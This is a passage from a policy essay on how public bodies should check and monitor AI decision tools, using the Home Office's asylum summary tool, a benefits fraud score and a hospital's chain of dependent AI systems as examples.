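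In April 2026, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox, and he said experts were still testing the search tool. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that this testing had stopped by August. The inbox for the summary tool received seven reports in four months. Illingworth reasonably takes this as evidence about the inbox rather than the tool, since people seldom use voluntary reporting.

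Illingworth also sees a conflict between the duty to read everything and the 23 minutes saved. The pilot measured time spent reviewing the transcript, so caseworkers may be saving time by reading less of it. They may also be reading faster because they already know the outline of a long interview, and users did describe the summary as a refresher. The Home Office could test this by planting mistakes in summaries of old cases and counting how many caseworkers notice.

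The best argument for the tools is that asylum decisions had serious faults without them. In the Home Office's routine checks for the year to October 2025, before the summary tool's rollout, 54% of decisions were satisfactory, 40% were unsatisfactory but had the right outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome, according to *An inspection of asylum casework June December 2025*, by the independent borders inspector. A good summary might well help a tired caseworker. But the Home Office already scores samples of decisions, so it could compare those made with and without an unchecked summary. It should have done this before giving the tool to everyone.

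The inspector is now considering whether to examine the tools, according to Bot Mutiny. Until there is a proper comparison, the Home Office has good evidence that the tools save time but weak evidence that they are safe. It should at least go back to checking every summary of the kinds that fail most often, add transcript references to the summaries, and show each claimant the summary before the decision.

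### What a small sample can show

The 0.3% figure combines the problem of estimating an error rate, which depends on how many outputs someone checks, with the separate problem of protecting the people concerned, which depends on the share of outputs checked.

An office that checks 30 of every 10,000 outputs is also checking 0.3%. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, there is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that it will find no errors, and it might then conclude that the system is working perfectly. The Home Office's 203 checks did reveal a problem, and with a sample that large, the chance of missing a 5% error rate completely is about one in 33,000.

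The experts' review was far too small to catch most of the bad summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The Open Rights Group's estimate of 70,000 cases covers four months, but the tool became operational only on 27 April, so the real number may be nearer 50,000. If 15% of 50,000 summaries were unfit for use, the experts found 30 out of 7,500.

A sample of 203 is also too small to compare groups. If it were divided equally among ten languages, the experts would check about 20 summaries in each. If 10% of the summaries in one language were wrong, they would have a 12% chance of finding no errors in that language. An adopter that suspects the system does worse for some groups should check more cases from those groups.

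### Monitoring after the launch

The adopter should agree on a monitoring plan before anyone signs the approval. For a score that the benefits agency uses to choose 100 investigations a month, the plan might look like this.

| Measure | How often | When to suspend the score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank fields, file formats and mix of claims | Every day | A required field changes or disappears |
| Share of claims flagged | Every week | It doubles or halves and nobody can explain why |
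| Flagged claims that prove fraudulent | Every month | Fewer than 30 in 100 |
| Appeals and complaints | Every month | Several have the same cause |
| Planted errors caught by reviewers | Every three months | Reviewers miss more than the approval allows |
| False flags in each group of claimants | Every three months | One group has clearly more than its share |

The limit is 30 because 30% of the investigations that now follow tip-offs find fraud. Suppose the score normally does better, at 40%. Fewer than 2% of months would then fall below 30 frauds by chance and cause a false alarm. If the true rate fell to 25%, the agency would have about an 85% chance of noticing in the first month.

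Someone must have the authority to switch the score off the same day, and staff need a way to do the work without it. If the agency gives up tip-offs altogether, it will be very reluctant to suspend the score when the figures get worse. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that no longer performs as expected, but these all take too long to protect people in the meantime.

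### How a system changes its own data

A working system can look as if it is failing. Of the 3,400 claims that the reminder model flags each month, 2,700 lack a document. If half of those claimants send the document after getting a letter, and the agency records the outcome when it closes the claim, the records will show only 1,350 missing documents. The measured positive predictive value will fall from 79% to 40%, although the model is as accurate as before. If the agency then retrains the model on these records, the model will learn to treat claimants who responded to a letter as if they had not needed one.

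The agency can avoid this problem by recording whether the document is missing before it sends the letter. When that isn't possible, it can send no letter to a small random group of flagged claimants and measure the model's accuracy on them. This is acceptable for a reminder, but withholding urgent medical treatment for the same purpose would be wrong.

Investigations can distort the data in the other direction. Suppose two regions have the same amount of fraud, but the agency uses the scores to assign 80 visits to the north and 20 to the south. If 40% of visits in each region find fraud, the agency records 32 frauds in the north and 8 in the south. If a developer treats all uninvestigated claims as honest, the next model's training data will show four times as much fraud in the north, and the agency will use that model's scores to assign even more visits there.

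The agency should therefore record why it chose each claim and, as with any selective labels, investigate some claims at random. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, 20 random investigations a month would find only two or three frauds a year. This is a slow way to discover what the score misses, but it is better than not checking at all.

### When one model depends on another

An update can also cause problems in a system that nobody has changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give, and System C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. System D helps allocate beds, based partly on System C's output.

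System A's vendor then releases a routine update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the old version put an 80-year-old's risk at 12% and the new one puts it at 8%. System C treats anyone above 10% as high-risk. The new estimate is better, but System C, which its makers tested with the old estimates, now raises an alarm for this patient only after worse readings. If the alarm comes too late, System D may also have given the patient's intensive care bed to someone else.

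Under the AI Act, the update to System A probably isn't a substantial modification, because the vendor planned for it. Nobody has modified the other three systems. Each vendor can correctly say that its own system is in order. CERRE doesn't settle who should be responsible for the combination, and the adopter is often the only one who can see all of it.

An adopter needs a list of which systems use which outputs. Before accepting an update, it can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and compare the final results, here the alarms and the beds. It should also ask vendors for notice of updates and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one.

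A narrow tool also needs to be tested again when a vendor replaces the language model beneath it. The Open Rights Group says that the Home Office's tools run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the ministry will have to switch to another model. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the results of the 2024 pilot would no longer describe the tool in use, so the ministry would have to test it again.

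### The agency's decision

The benefits agency should refuse to use the reminder score to suspend payments, because the score doesn't predict fraud and human review can't make up for that. The official in charge of payments should sign the refusal and list suspension and investigation among the model's excluded uses, so that any manager who later proposes the same use can find the decision.

The agency can keep using the model for reminder letters and extend it to phone calls that help people complete their claims. Every few months, it should check the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with whether a document was missing before anyone contacted the claimant.

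The agency can also build the separate points score based on contradictions between documents. The first approval should cover only the trial comparing the score with tip-offs as a way of choosing investigations. It should take effect only after the agency has met its legal duties as the provider, and expire when the trial ends. If by then using the score hasn't uncovered clearly more fraud than using tip-offs, or has led to investigations of many more honest people, the agency should stop using it.
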